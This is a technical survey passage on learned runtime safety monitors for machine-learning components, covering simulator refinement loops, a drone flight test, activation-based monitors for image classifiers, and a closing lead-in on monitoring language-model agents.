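The monitor was a decision tree with five inputs: the distances from the car's two front corners to the parked car, the rate at which each distance was changing, and the steering angle. It read windows of 5 time steps and had to predict a collision 10 steps (one simulated second) ahead. When it raised an alarm, the car braked. For each scenario, the loop went through 50 rounds of 2,000 new simulation runs, 100,000 in total, and retrained the tree from scratch in every round.

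In scenario I, the parked car is ahead of the moving one, and a collision is guaranteed if they are in the same lane and impossible otherwise. The monitor gets an extra input indicating whether they share a lane, so a single test is enough. Scenario II drops the guarantee and the extra input and places the cars in randomly chosen lanes. In scenario III, the moving car starts at the roadside behind the parked one and pulls out around it, so the outcome depends much more on the steering.

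| Scenario | Collisions without monitor | Collisions with final monitor | Runs with an alarm | Runs with a late alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 27.40% | 0.00% | 27.40% | 0.00% |
| II | 38.40% | 2.50% | 40.15% | 2.50% |
| III | 35.48% | 5.40% | 74.13% | 5.40% |

A late alarm means that the car crashed and the monitor had not raised an alarm 10 steps (one second) earlier. Cluitmans also counted collisions, because a car that starts braking on time may still crash. The two rates are equal in all three scenarios, so one second was enough to brake whenever the alarm came on time.

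The thesis gives no false-alarm rate, but limits on it can be calculated from the table. In scenario III, alarms occurred in 74.13% of runs, but only 35.48% of runs ended in a collision without the monitor. At least 38.65% of all runs therefore had a needless alarm, which is 60% of the runs that would have ended safely without the monitor. The same subtraction for scenario II gives a minimum of 1.75% of all runs. The maximum there is 4.25%, because the monitor prevented a collision in 35.90% of runs, and all of those must have had a justified alarm.

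Cluitmans blames overfitting for the result in scenario III, meaning that the tree learned accidental details of its training runs. The tree grew from 213 nodes to 415, and in some later rounds the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every run. Early in the loop, the alarm and collision rates were both fairly low, and Cluitmans suggests that the monitors from those rounds were better overall. It would therefore be sensible to keep the monitor from every round and choose among them with a separate test. The figures in the table can't serve as that test because they come from the set of runs used to train the first monitor.

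### Why a loop may fail to settle

One cause is a conflict between counterexamples. Suppose a monitor reads only the distance to a parked car, and the moving car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The moving car's stopping distance, *v*²/(2*a*), is 14.4 metres at 12 metres per second but only 2.5 metres at 5 metres per second. A monitor that raises its alarm below 10 metres misses the failure when the car is 14 metres away at the higher speed. The loop adds that run, and the next monitor raises its alarm below 15 metres. It then gives a false alarm when the car is 12 metres away at the lower speed. No distance threshold is right for both speeds, so further rounds only change the balance between missed failures and false alarms.

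If the monitor also reads the closing speed, the two cases are easy to tell apart. But the boundary between safe and unsafe is now the curve *distance* = *v*²/10, which a decision tree can only approximate in steps. Each round finds new counterexamples close to the curve, and the tree adds steps to fit them. Cluitmans gives this as a possible reason for the large trees, since distance and closing speed are numerically related, and proposes trying random forests, neural networks, or trees that test several quantities at once. Trees of this last kind take much more computation and can also overfit.

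The monitor's interventions also hide the correct labels. When the monitor raises an alarm, the car brakes and no collision follows, the recorded run does not show whether the alarm prevented a collision or there was never going to be one. If the program treats every alarm without a later violation as false, it mislabels the alarms that prevented collisions, and the next monitor learns not to raise an alarm in those situations. If it leaves all such windows out, it adds only missed failures, and the monitors drift towards constant alarms. The thesis does not separate this effect from overfitting in scenario III.

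The obvious remedy is to simulate the scene again with the monitor switched off. Cluitmans could not do this because a single random seed determined the whole series of scenes, and the driving program drew random numbers from the same seed. A run that ended early because of an alarm drew fewer numbers, which changed every later scene. A simulator can avoid this problem by giving each run its own seed, or by saving its state at the moment of the alarm and continuing from there without braking, but neither is possible on a road.

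Interventions also change which situations occur. Runs without a monitor include many close approaches at full speed. When a monitor brakes early, close approaches become rare, and the new runs instead contain cars that are slowing down or standing in the lane. A monitor trained mainly on the new runs would have few examples of close approaches to learn from and might let them happen again. Cluitmans reduced this risk by keeping all the old runs in the training data. However, an error rate measured with one monitor still does not apply to the next, because the next one leads the car into different situations.

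The loop may also stop too early. If the remaining failures occur in one run out of 100,000, a round of 2,000 random runs has only a 2% chance of containing at least one, so the loop will probably stop with the defect still in place. VerifAI can concentrate its search on likely failures, but Cluitmans used only Scenic, which draws its scenes without regard to earlier results. However, the share of failures among the runs in a concentrated search no longer matches how often they occur in use.

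Even random sampling gives the correct share only for the scenes the engineers described. In Cluitmans's scenarios, between 27% and 38% of the unmonitored runs ended in a collision, far more than on any real road. Almost all of the alarms from the scenario II monitor were justified in the simulation. If it had the same error rates in traffic where one encounter in 1,000 would end in a collision, it would give between 28 and 74 false alarms for each justified one.

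### Choosing runs by uncertainty

A refinement loop can also simulate the cases in which the monitor's prediction is least certain, even if the monitor has not made a mistake. Luca Bortolussi and colleagues took this approach in *neural predictive monitoring*, which they developed for systems with a known mathematical model. With such a model, a verification tool can calculate whether the system could reach an unsafe state from any given state within the horizon. The tool is too slow to use while the system is running, so Bortolussi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict its results.

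They also estimated the uncertainty of each of the network's predictions, either by comparing it with predictions on a separate set of labelled states or by using a network that produces a probability distribution. At run time, the monitor rejects predictions that are too uncertain. During training, the verification tool labels the states with uncertain predictions, and the network learns from the enlarged data. These labels are better than those from a simulated run because they account for every continuation and no intervention can distort them. However, the method depends on the model, and nobody has an exact model of what a camera will see on a road.

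Another way to reduce errors is to learn several monitors and combine their verdicts. Cluitmans describes an extension of the ODD framework that trains an ensemble of decision trees, then either takes a majority vote or uses a bandit algorithm, explained below, to choose the action with the least risk. If three trees are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong in only 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases, and the error falls exponentially as more such trees are added. But the errors of monitors with the same inputs are rarely independent. For example, three copies of the static TaxiNet monitor, each trained on different runs, would all have missed the failures on the skid marks.

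### Monitors that choose among controllers

The monitors described so far switch between one controller and its fallback. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a car with up to 15 neural-network controllers, some of which drive better in rain and others in sunshine. Averaging the controllers' outputs, the usual approach, dilutes the output of the one that suits the conditions. The paper's monitor instead picks a single controller, or a fail-safe controller if none seems safe enough.

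The monitor reads the current *context* ξ, a list of numbers that describes the weather, the time of day, whether the car is at an intersection and how far away the next car is. It estimates the probability that controller *c* will violate the specification as

*p*(*c*, ξ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_c · ξ)),

where θ_c contains one weight for each feature of the context. If the weighted sum θ_c · ξ is −3 for one controller and −1 for another, the estimated risks are about 0.05 and 0.27, and the monitor picks the first. If it may accept only a risk of up to 0.04, it switches to the fail-safe controller.

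The weights come from a *contextual bandit* algorithm, a method for repeatedly choosing among options when the best option depends on the circumstances. In each round, the algorithm selects the combination of context and controller whose risk is most uncertain, simulates it, records whether a violation occurred and estimates the weights again. The uncertainty is

√(ξᵀ H_c⁻¹ ξ), with H_c = Σ *p_s*(1 − *p_s*) ξ_s ξ_sᵀ,

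where the sum covers all earlier runs *s* with controller *c*, and *p_s* is the estimated risk in run *s*. A context that resembles many earlier runs has a low uncertainty, and one that resembles none of them has a high one.

#### The regret bound

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove a bound on the monitor's *regret*. For a single context, the regret is the violation probability of the chosen controller minus that of the best available one, and the bound applies to the context where this difference is largest. After *T* rounds, with high probability, the regret is at most a constant times

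√(log(*T*)² / *T*) = log(*T*) / √*T*.

This expression is about 0.22 for 1,000 rounds and 0.036 for 100,000, so a hundred times as many simulations reduce it by a factor of six.

The proof bounds the error in the estimated risk of every controller in every context, then derives the regret from that bound. This makes the result more useful than a regret bound alone, which would not guarantee safety. If all 15 controllers failed in half of the runs, a monitor could have no regret and still choose a dangerous controller every time. With accurate risk estimates, it would switch to the fail-safe controller.

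However, the constant is large, because it grows with the number of controllers times the number of features, which is at least 60 for 15 controllers and four features. After the 1,000 rounds used in most of the experiments, the bound is therefore probably above 1, which makes it uninformative, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The constant also contains the square root of the largest possible value of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). This value is 4 if all the risks are 0.5, but about 1,000 if some controller has a risk of 0.001 in some context, in which case reaching the same bound takes roughly 250 times as many rounds. The guarantee is weakest for controllers that rarely fail, which are the ones an engineer would want to install.

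The proof also assumes that the true risk follows the logistic formula, in which each feature contributes separately to the weighted sum. For example, a controller might have a risk of 0.01 in dry daylight, in rain at noon and at a dry sunset. To fit these three conditions, the weights for rain and sunset must both be zero. The formula then gives a risk of 0.01 for rain at sunset, even if the controller fails there every time. Engineers can add a feature for the combination if they anticipate it. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues point out that a neural network could compute the features from raw data before the logistic formula is applied, which is common practice with bandit algorithms. The bound does not cover monitors that are neural networks.

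#### Results in the driving simulator

The experiments used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the steering scenario, a run counted as a violation if the car left its lane for more than 30 time steps. The urban scenario added other cars and pedestrians, and collisions also counted as violations. Each context was a combination of weather, road type and distances sorted into five ranges, which gave 140 contexts for the steering scenario and 700 for the urban one. Each monitor was then tested in 500 simulations.

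The monitor helped most when each controller had learned from only one kind of context and the 15 controllers together covered all the contexts in the test. Averaging their outputs led to violations in more than half of the steering runs and almost 90% of the urban ones. Choosing one controller at a time improved the share of safe runs by around 30%, even without the fail-safe controller. With the fail-safe controller available and up to 30% unnecessary switches allowed, 80% of the steering runs and 70% of the urban runs were safe.

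When the same controllers drove in the full range of contexts, no method kept even half of the runs safe without the fail-safe controller. A mixture-of-experts model, in which a neural network decides how much each controller contributes, steered slightly better than the new monitor, but the monitor did better once it was allowed 5% unnecessary switches. When all the controllers had learned from every context, choosing among them helped little, and simple averaging steered slightly better when the fail-safe controller was off.

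Selecting uncertain cases helped mainly in the urban scenario. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues compared their monitor with a neural network trained on randomly chosen runs. The network eventually achieved a higher share of safe runs, but by then it was switching to the fail-safe controller unnecessarily in about 47% of cases, while their monitor had made no unnecessary switches. For steering, random runs were about as useful for training a neural network as selected ones.

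A car that violates its specification in one run out of five is nowhere near fit for the road, though these are good results for a comparison of methods. The learned controllers were often poor, and a monitor can't choose a safe controller when there isn't one. The fail-safe controller in the steering scenario was based on CARLA's own lane-following routine, and a real car would need a substitute for that routine. The monitor uses only the present context and does not predict how it will change. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues leave contexts with a history to future work.

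### From the simulator to a flight test

A refinement loop can find only failures that the simulator can produce. In the simulator that Cluitmans used, colliding cars passed through each other. Some windows in which the cars overlapped would have counted as safe because the cars had separated again ten steps later, so Cluitmans made the car stop as soon as it touched the other one. Other unrealistic features are harder to notice, such as the thesis's simulated distance sensors, which have no noise and cover all directions, or a rendered runway without skid marks.

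The German Aerospace Center tested an ODD monitor in flight in October 2022. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe twelve flights with a six-rotor drone that stood in for an air taxi. The taxi must not land if anyone is on the landing site, so a neural network on board searched the camera images for people there. The tests used mannequins in place of people.

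The engineers set this monitor's limits by hand instead of learning them from data. Based on the network's training images and their own judgement, they chose an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical and a position inside a permitted area. These limits describe an operational design domain (ODD) in EASA's sense, the conditions the network was designed for. The flights followed the same route, but several were planned to break the limits, at altitudes of 10 and 80 metres, at 15 metres per second or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

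The drone recorded 6,993 images. Torens and colleagues later labelled 587 of them by hand and compared the network's performance inside and outside the limits.

| | All labelled images | Images within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of mannequins found) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The limits clearly separate better conditions from worse ones, but they do not make the network reliable. It still missed 13% of the mannequins when every monitored quantity was within its limits and the monitor would raise no alarm. The paper points out that a taxi hovering over the landing site can photograph it many times, since the network processes up to 15 images per second. But consecutive images are almost identical, so if the network misses a person in one, it may well miss the same person in the next. The comparison also applies all the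 limits at once, so it does not show which of them matter or how many good detections each one discards.

A second monitor checked the images. For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The tape hardly changed brightness, saturation or entropy (a measure of contrast), but it greatly reduced the amount of edges in the picture. This amount never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 on the flights within the limits, so any threshold in between would have separated the two groups perfectly. The experiment identified a useful feature, although the team tried only one kind of blur, on a single flight.

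The flights revealed some problems that would have been easy to overlook in a simulation, where every quantity is readily available. The drone's positioning system measured altitude relative to a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, not the ground below, so the altitude monitor had to subtract the terrain height taken from a map. An error in the map would shift the monitor's limits without warning. The software that passed sensor data to the monitor required an unstable version of the flight-control program, which might have failed in mid-air, so the team installed two flight controllers, one to fly the drone and one to send data to the monitor. One flight ended after two minutes because of a power problem.

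The flights did not test whether an alarm would have led to a safe landing elsewhere, because the monitor's verdicts went to an operator's screen on the ground and not to the autopilot. Torens and colleagues leave connecting the monitor to the autopilot for future work. Since the monitor never intervened, the recorded images show how the network performed both when the monitor would have raised an alarm and when it would have stayed silent, which avoids one difficulty of the refinement loop.

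## Tests on recorded images: monitors that read the network's own activations

Engineers can add features such as skid marks or edge amounts to a monitor's inputs only after thinking of them. A network that has learned to recognise traffic signs already computes many features of its own as *activations*, the numbers that each neuron passes to the next layer. Several research groups have built monitors from these numbers. They run the trained network on its training images again and record how its neurons respond. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when a response is unlike those recorded. This requires neither a simulator nor a list of operating conditions, and researchers can test the monitor on standard collections of labelled images.

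### Patterns of active neurons

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) reduces each activation to a single bit. In many networks, a neuron outputs max(0, *x*), where *x* is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is either off (zero) or on (above zero). The monitor reads the pattern of on and off neurons in a layer near the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features. For each class, it stores the patterns of all training images that the network classified correctly. When the network later assigns an image to a class, the monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern is not among those stored for that class.

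Suppose the layer has four neurons, and the stop signs in the training data produced only the patterns 1100 and 1101. A new image that the network classifies as a stop sign produces 1001, so the monitor raises an alarm. This may be too strict, since 1001 differs from 1101 in only one neuron. The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their *Hamming distance*, and engineers can widen the monitor to accept every pattern within a chosen distance of a stored one. At distance 1, it accepts 8 of the 16 possible patterns, including 1001. At distance 2, it accepts 14, and only 0010 and 0011 still trigger an alarm. At distance 3, it accepts all 16 and can never raise an alarm.

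A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, and each stored pattern has 820 others within distance 2, so a plain list soon becomes unwieldy. Cheng and colleagues instead use a *binary decision diagram*, a compact flow chart that tests one neuron at a time. If the stored patterns are 1100 and 1101, the chart checks that neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off, then accepts without testing neuron 4, which makes no difference. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron. The stored set is also easy to widen, because deleting the test of neuron 1 admits the patterns that differ only there. Doing this separately for each neuron and combining the results gives every pattern within distance 1 of a stored one.

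These diagrams become impractical above roughly 200 neurons. In larger layers, the engineers monitor only the neurons with the most influence on a class, measured by how much a slight change in a neuron's output changes the score for that class. For the last layer before the output, this measure is usually just the weight connecting the neuron to the class.

### What the published rates leave out

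Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on two small networks. One classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and misclassified 1.19% of the 10,000 test images. The other classifies German traffic signs and misclassified 3.27%. They monitored all 40 neurons of a layer in the digit network. For the traffic signs, they built a monitor only for the stop sign, using 21 of 84 neurons. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures and does not appear in their paper.

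| Images | Distance | Inputs flagged | Flagged inputs that were misclassified | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 31% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 63% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 84% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | unknown |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | at least 12% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | at least 12% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | at least 25% |

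At distance 3, the stop-sign monitor flagged only 4.58% of the inputs, and more than half of its alarms were justified, but the paper does not report how many errors it missed. For the digits, that number can be calculated. The network made 119 errors, and at distance 2 the monitor flagged 60 images, 19 of them errors, so it missed the other 100. At distance 0 it missed only 37 errors but raised 684 false alarms.

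For the stop signs, the share of errors that the monitor missed can only be given a lower limit, because the error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 kinds of sign. Flagged errors made up 3.33% of the inputs at distance 0 (32.92% × 10.13%) and 2.50% at distance 3, so at distance 3 the monitor missed at least a quarter of the errors. The test was probably very small, since all eight percentages fit a set of 240 images in which the monitor at distance 3 flagged 11, six of them errors. With so few alarms, a 95% confidence interval for the share that were justified runs from 23% to 83%.

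Cheng and colleagues choose the distance using a separate set of labelled images, increasing it until an alarm is likely to coincide with an error. This criterion does not count the errors the monitor misses. On the digits, raising the distance from 0 to 2 tripled the share of alarms that coincided with an error, but missed errors rose from 37 to 100.

They also emphasise a guarantee that statistical methods lack: every alarm marks a pattern that is absent from the stored set. This makes the monitor sound in Aceto and colleagues' sense, but an alarm shows only that the pattern is unfamiliar, and the monitor can still miss failures. (A later variant adds a proof about small changes to the input, which the section on proofs covers.) The frequency of alarms is still useful to developers. If a monitor that flagged 0.6% of the test images starts flagging 5% of images on the road, the network is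 probably meeting conditions that its training data did not cover.

### Boxes of minimum and maximum values

An on-off pattern ignores how strongly a neuron responds. If a neuron's output was between 2 and 3 for every stop sign in the training data, an output of 50 is suspicious, but the pattern monitor treats it as "on", the same as an output of 2. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records the smallest and largest output of each neuron. For two neurons, these limits form a rectangle, and for 40 neurons, a 40-dimensional box. The monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's output is outside its range.

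A box for a layer of 40 neurons is only 80 numbers, so it takes little memory to store and little time to check. In the digit test, the box monitor checked 10,000 images in about 2 seconds using four layers, while the pattern monitor took 17 seconds using one. The pattern monitor also ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons, with 8 gigabytes available. Building the boxes took 8 seconds, compared with 48 for the patterns, but the training images had to be grouped before the boxes could be built (explained below), which took another 159 seconds.

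Henzinger and colleagues tested for *novelty*, meaning inputs from classes the network never learned. They trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and tested them on all of them. A network always misclassifies an image from an unknown class, because the right answer is not among its outputs. The usual safeguard is to reject answers with confidence below a threshold such as 0.9, but networks often assign high confidence to images they can't classify correctly. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a tutorial on these methods, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it labeled about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence of at least 0.95.

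Engineers can refine several settings of the box monitor, including the number of layers it monitors. If the monitor accepts an image only when every monitored layer accepts it, extra layers can only add alarms, and in the digit tests most of the additional alarms were correct. Extra layers helped most when the network knew only a few classes. Engineers can also enlarge the boxes. For a network that knew five digits and was also shown five unknown ones, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. The traffic-sign collection has fewer than 1,000 training images for each class, too few for the boxes to cover the normal range of activations, so Henzinger and colleagues enlarged them by 10% from the start.

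"Octagons" are more complicated shapes that also restrict how each pair of neurons can vary together. They took 121 seconds on one layer, while boxes on four layers took 2 seconds, detected more novel digits and raised fewer false alarms.

Henzinger and colleagues regard false alarms as a sign of insufficient training data. Once the boxes cover everything that the known classes can produce, every alarm is genuine. To simulate this, they enlarged the boxes to include the test images of the known classes. This necessarily removed the false alarms, because a box can't reject an image that helped to define it. More informatively, the monitor still detected almost as many novel images with the larger boxes.

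Another setting is how many neurons must leave their range before the monitor raises an alarm. The tutorial describes a method by Hashemi and colleagues that sets each neuron's range to its mean plus or minus a few standard deviations and allows a fixed number of neurons to fall outside their ranges. If the outputs of 40 neurons were normally distributed and independent, at least one would be more than three standard deviations from its mean in about 10% of ordinary images, but two or more would be in only 0.5%. However, the tutorial warns against assuming a normal distribution. Without that assumption, a single neuron could be more than three standard deviations from its mean in up to 11% of images.

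### Splitting the boxes and using wrong predictions

A single box can contain a lot of empty space. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, illustrate this with a tiny network that has two output neurons. Four images that it correctly assigns to class 1 produce the outputs

(0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71).

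Two images of class 2, which the network wrongly assigns to class 1, produce the values (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A box around the values for the four correctly classified images extends from 0.078 to 0.79 in one direction and from 0.062 to 0.71 in the other, so it also contains both errors. If the monitor instead uses one small box for the first two correct images and another for the last two, both errors fall between the boxes and trigger an alarm.

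Henzinger and colleagues had already split their boxes in this way, using a standard clustering algorithm to group similar activations. The algorithm adds clusters until another one would improve the grouping by less than a threshold τ, so a smaller τ gives more, smaller boxes.

Wu and colleagues added a measure of how much empty space the splitting removes. They divide each side of the original box into as many intervals as there are data points, which produces a grid, and define coverage as the fraction of grid cells that the small boxes touch. With five points and two neurons, the grid has 25 cells. If the small boxes touch seven of them, the coverage is 7/25 = 0.28. An engineer can calculate the coverage for different values of τ to see where splitting makes a difference and which values are worth trying.

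They also build boxes around the network's wrong predictions, which the earlier monitors discarded. If an activation lies only in a box of correct predictions, the monitor accepts it. If it lies in boxes of both kinds, the verdict is "uncertain", and in all other cases the monitor rejects it. Many uncertain verdicts mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network does not separate correct predictions from wrong ones at that layer. Splitting the boxes further can show which is the cause, because the overlap disappears only if the boxes were too coarse.

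In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for a digit classifier, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of τ. They tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. False alarms were rare, but most monitors missed many of the inputs they should have rejected. Very small values of τ reduced the misses, but if τ is so small that each training image gets its own box, the monitor rejects nearly every new input. Some digits were much more sensitive to τ than others, and choosing τ separately for each digit worked better than using one value for all.

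The best layer to monitor also has to be found by trial. It was the output layer for digits, but usually the fourth layer from the end for a network that classifies clothing. Wu and colleagues found no general rule for predicting which layer would be best.

Monitors built from wrong predictions also have few examples to draw on, and fewer still when the network is more accurate. The digit classifier was right on 99.76% of its 60,000 training images, which leaves about 144 errors, or an average of 14 per digit.

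### Asking a person for labels

Adjusting the boxes doesn't help a network recognise a class it never learned. At best, the monitor rejects every image of that class. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) presents a method called *active monitoring*, in which the monitor requests the correct label from a person whenever it raises an alarm. These labels are then used to update both the monitor and a copy of the network.

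Their monitor measures how far an activation is from the training data instead of only checking whether it is inside a box. If a cluster has its centre at *c* and the box around it has the radius *r_i* in the direction of neuron *i*, the distance of an activation *p* is

*d*(*p*) = max over *i* of |*c_i* − *p_i*| / *r_i*.

If a class has several clusters, the monitor uses the distance to the nearest one. At first, it raises an alarm at distances above 1, which is roughly the edge of the box. The person who labels the image also sees the distance, which indicates how unusual the image is.

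If the alarm was false and fewer than 90% of recent alarms have been justified, the program recalculates the cluster centres and raises the threshold *d*\* for that class to

*d*\* + (*d* − *d*\*) × *s*\*/*s*,

where *s* is the number of labelled images collected for the class and *s*\* is a fixed number, about 300 for the digits. With a threshold of 1, a false alarm at distance 1.5 and 600 collected images, the new threshold is 1.25. If the alarm was justified, the program keeps the labelled image. Once it has enough images of a new class, it gives the copy of the network an additional output, retrains it and builds a monitor for the class.

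Lukina and colleagues started with networks trained on about half of the classes in each of five image datasets. They limited the number of labels and compared their distance monitor with a box monitor and a confidence threshold of 0.9.

| Images | Label limit | Known classes, start to end (total) | Justified alarms: distance / boxes / confidence | Accuracy: adapted network / trained on all classes |
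|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3,000 | 5 to 10 (10) | 81% / 60% / 71% | 97% / 99% |
| Clothing | 3,000 | 5 to 9 (10) | 74% / 54% / 70% | 79% / 91% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 2,500 | 5 to 10 (10) | 75% / 61% / 53% | 54% / 79% |
| Traffic signs | 1,960 | 22 to 37 (43) | 67% / 70% / 75% | 87% / 88% |
| Letters and digits | 11,280 | 24 to 42 (47) | 81% / 71% / 69% | 71% / 86% |

The distance monitor had the highest share of justified alarms in every collection except the traffic signs. These shares look less impressive beside those of a monitor that raised alarms at random. On the digits, 48% of its alarms were justified, because about half the incoming images belonged to unknown classes at the start. The adapted networks learned most of the new classes but often classified them poorly. Lukina and colleagues intend the adapted copy to support the monitor, not to replace the original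 network.

They assume that the person is always available and always right. Retraining took from under half a minute for the digit network to about six minutes for the network that reads letters and digits, and rebuilding the CIFAR10 monitor took 41 minutes. Such delays would be acceptable for a robot learning the objects in a new home but too long for a car in traffic.

The loop in the previous section collects both missed failures and false alarms, but active monitoring collects no missed failures, because the person labels only the images that triggered an alarm. When the program adjusts a threshold, it always makes the monitor more permissive. The published results report the share of alarms that were justified, but not the share of novel images that the monitor missed. Sending the person a small random sample of accepted images as well would reveal misses, but it would require more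 labelling.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Most of these tests measure how well a monitor recognises unfamiliar images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong thing to measure, because the danger to a system comes from wrong outputs. A network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one, so even a monitor that perfectly distinguished the two kinds of image would raise false alarms and miss errors.

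"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. The photographs don't become unfamiliar at any obvious step, but it is usually clear whether the network classified a given photograph correctly.

They then tested how useful a perfect novelty detector would be. They could simulate one because they knew which test images came from the network's own collection and which they had added. They used 27 sets of added images and two types of network, giving 54 combinations. Some of the added images showed new classes, others were photographs that the researchers had blurred, brightened or pixelated, and others contained small alterations designed to fool the network. For new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median case, and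 it did worse on the altered photographs.

The figure for new classes is probably too favourable for most applications, because it depends on how many novel images the test contains. Suppose a network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 familiar images, and the test adds 10,000 images from new classes, all of which the network must misclassify. A perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If only 100 images come from new classes, it catches 100 of 600, or 17%. A car that rarely encounters a new kind of object is closer to the second case.

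Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The ranking changed when they counted detected errors instead of detected novelties, so an engineer who relies on a novelty test can choose the wrong monitor. The box monitor, for example, caught the largest share of errors, but this was not apparent from the novelty results.

This work recommends leaving out training images that the network misclassifies when building a monitor, since these tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. One network misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images. Removing such images raised the average share of errors that a simple box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of justified alarms stayed at about 68%. The pattern monitor and the original box monitor already left these images out, and the experiment confirmed that this helps a little.

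The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues comes close to defending the familiarity approach. At run time, a monitor has no correct labels to show whether an object is really there, so it cannot detect errors directly. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as a disagreement with another sensor, a violation of the laws of physics, an object that vanishes between two images, or an unusual response inside the network. This is a good reason to build monitors that look for unfamiliar activations, but it does not answer the objection about testing, because correct labels are available in a test. The two positions are compatible, and Guérin and colleagues themselves expect most novelty detectors to work as error detectors without modification.

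The tutorial also states that the field has no rigorous method for designing and validating such detectors. It lists a weakness in its own demonstration, which tests a digit classifier with clothing as the only unfamiliar images. The experiment with 480 monitors has the same weakness, since a shirt looks nothing like a digit. A badly written 7 that the network classifies as a 1 would be a harder and more relevant test.

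Later work has moved towards counting errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. Dario and colleagues go further and classify every monitor that reads a network's activations or outputs as an error detector. They argue that an unusual activation may come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and that the monitor can't distinguish between the two. They reserve the term "out-of-distribution monitor" for monitors that examine only the input.

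Dario and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of monitor, and built a chain of three for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted approach. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. The third is a box monitor on the network's last layer. If fog or a faulty camera spoils the image, the recorded position is still normal, so only the second and third monitors could detect the problem.

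The same project shows that training data can differ considerably from the permitted conditions. Of the 12,212 training images in the runway collection, 36% were outside the approach the designers had specified. Dario and colleagues removed these images before training. A monitor built from the full collection would have treated the conditions in them as familiar.

The scores from 2018 to 2021 are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from small networks that assign one label to each image. The tutorial reports that by 2023 a team had extended on-off patterns to the convolutional layers of image networks and stored them on graphics processors without decision diagrams, with results among the best at the time. But a network in a car or an aircraft has to find objects in a scene as well as name them, and in 2026 Dario and colleagues still found very few monitors designed for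 that task.

### Training on deliberately degraded images

Since errors are scarce in the training data, engineers can produce them on purpose. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, do this for a network that reads traffic signs. They start with clear images and add effects such as haze and blur at several strengths. For haze, each pixel value *x* becomes

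(1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*,

where *C* is the colour of the haze and ε its strength, from 0 to 1. This reduces every contrast in the image by the factor 1 − ε. At a strength of 0.8, a brightness difference of 200 between a digit and its background shrinks to 40.

Vardal and colleagues apply every combination of five haze strengths and five blur strengths to the whole collection, which produces 25 degraded sets. They run the sign-reading network on each set and label the set according to the network's accuracy. For example, a set might be labeled "normal operation" if accuracy is above 90% and "emergency stop" if it is below 20%. They then train a second network, the monitor, to predict the label from an image. The monitor receives the same camera images as the sign-reading network and doesn't need access to that network's activations.

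Every image in a set gets the same label, whether or not the network read the sign correctly. In a set of 100 images with an accuracy of 15%, the 15 signs that the network read correctly are also labelled "emergency stop". In a set of 100 with an accuracy of 92%, the eight errors count as normal operation. The monitor therefore learns to judge how bad the viewing conditions are, which is useful for deciding whether a car should slow down in fog, but it does not learn to detect individual errors in good visibility. It also sees examples only of the effects that the engineers thought to simulate. Training on haze or blur does not prepare the monitor for a branch that covers half of a speed sign on a clear day.

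## Monitors for language models: recorded runs and production traffic

The TaxiNet monitors take a few numbers as input and predict one kind of failure. A language model reads and writes text, and people use the same model for tasks as different as answering medical questions and repairing software. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a request to a tool, such as a calendar or a file system, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next step. A run can last hundreds of steps, and the monitor can observe the model's text, its tool calls and the results.

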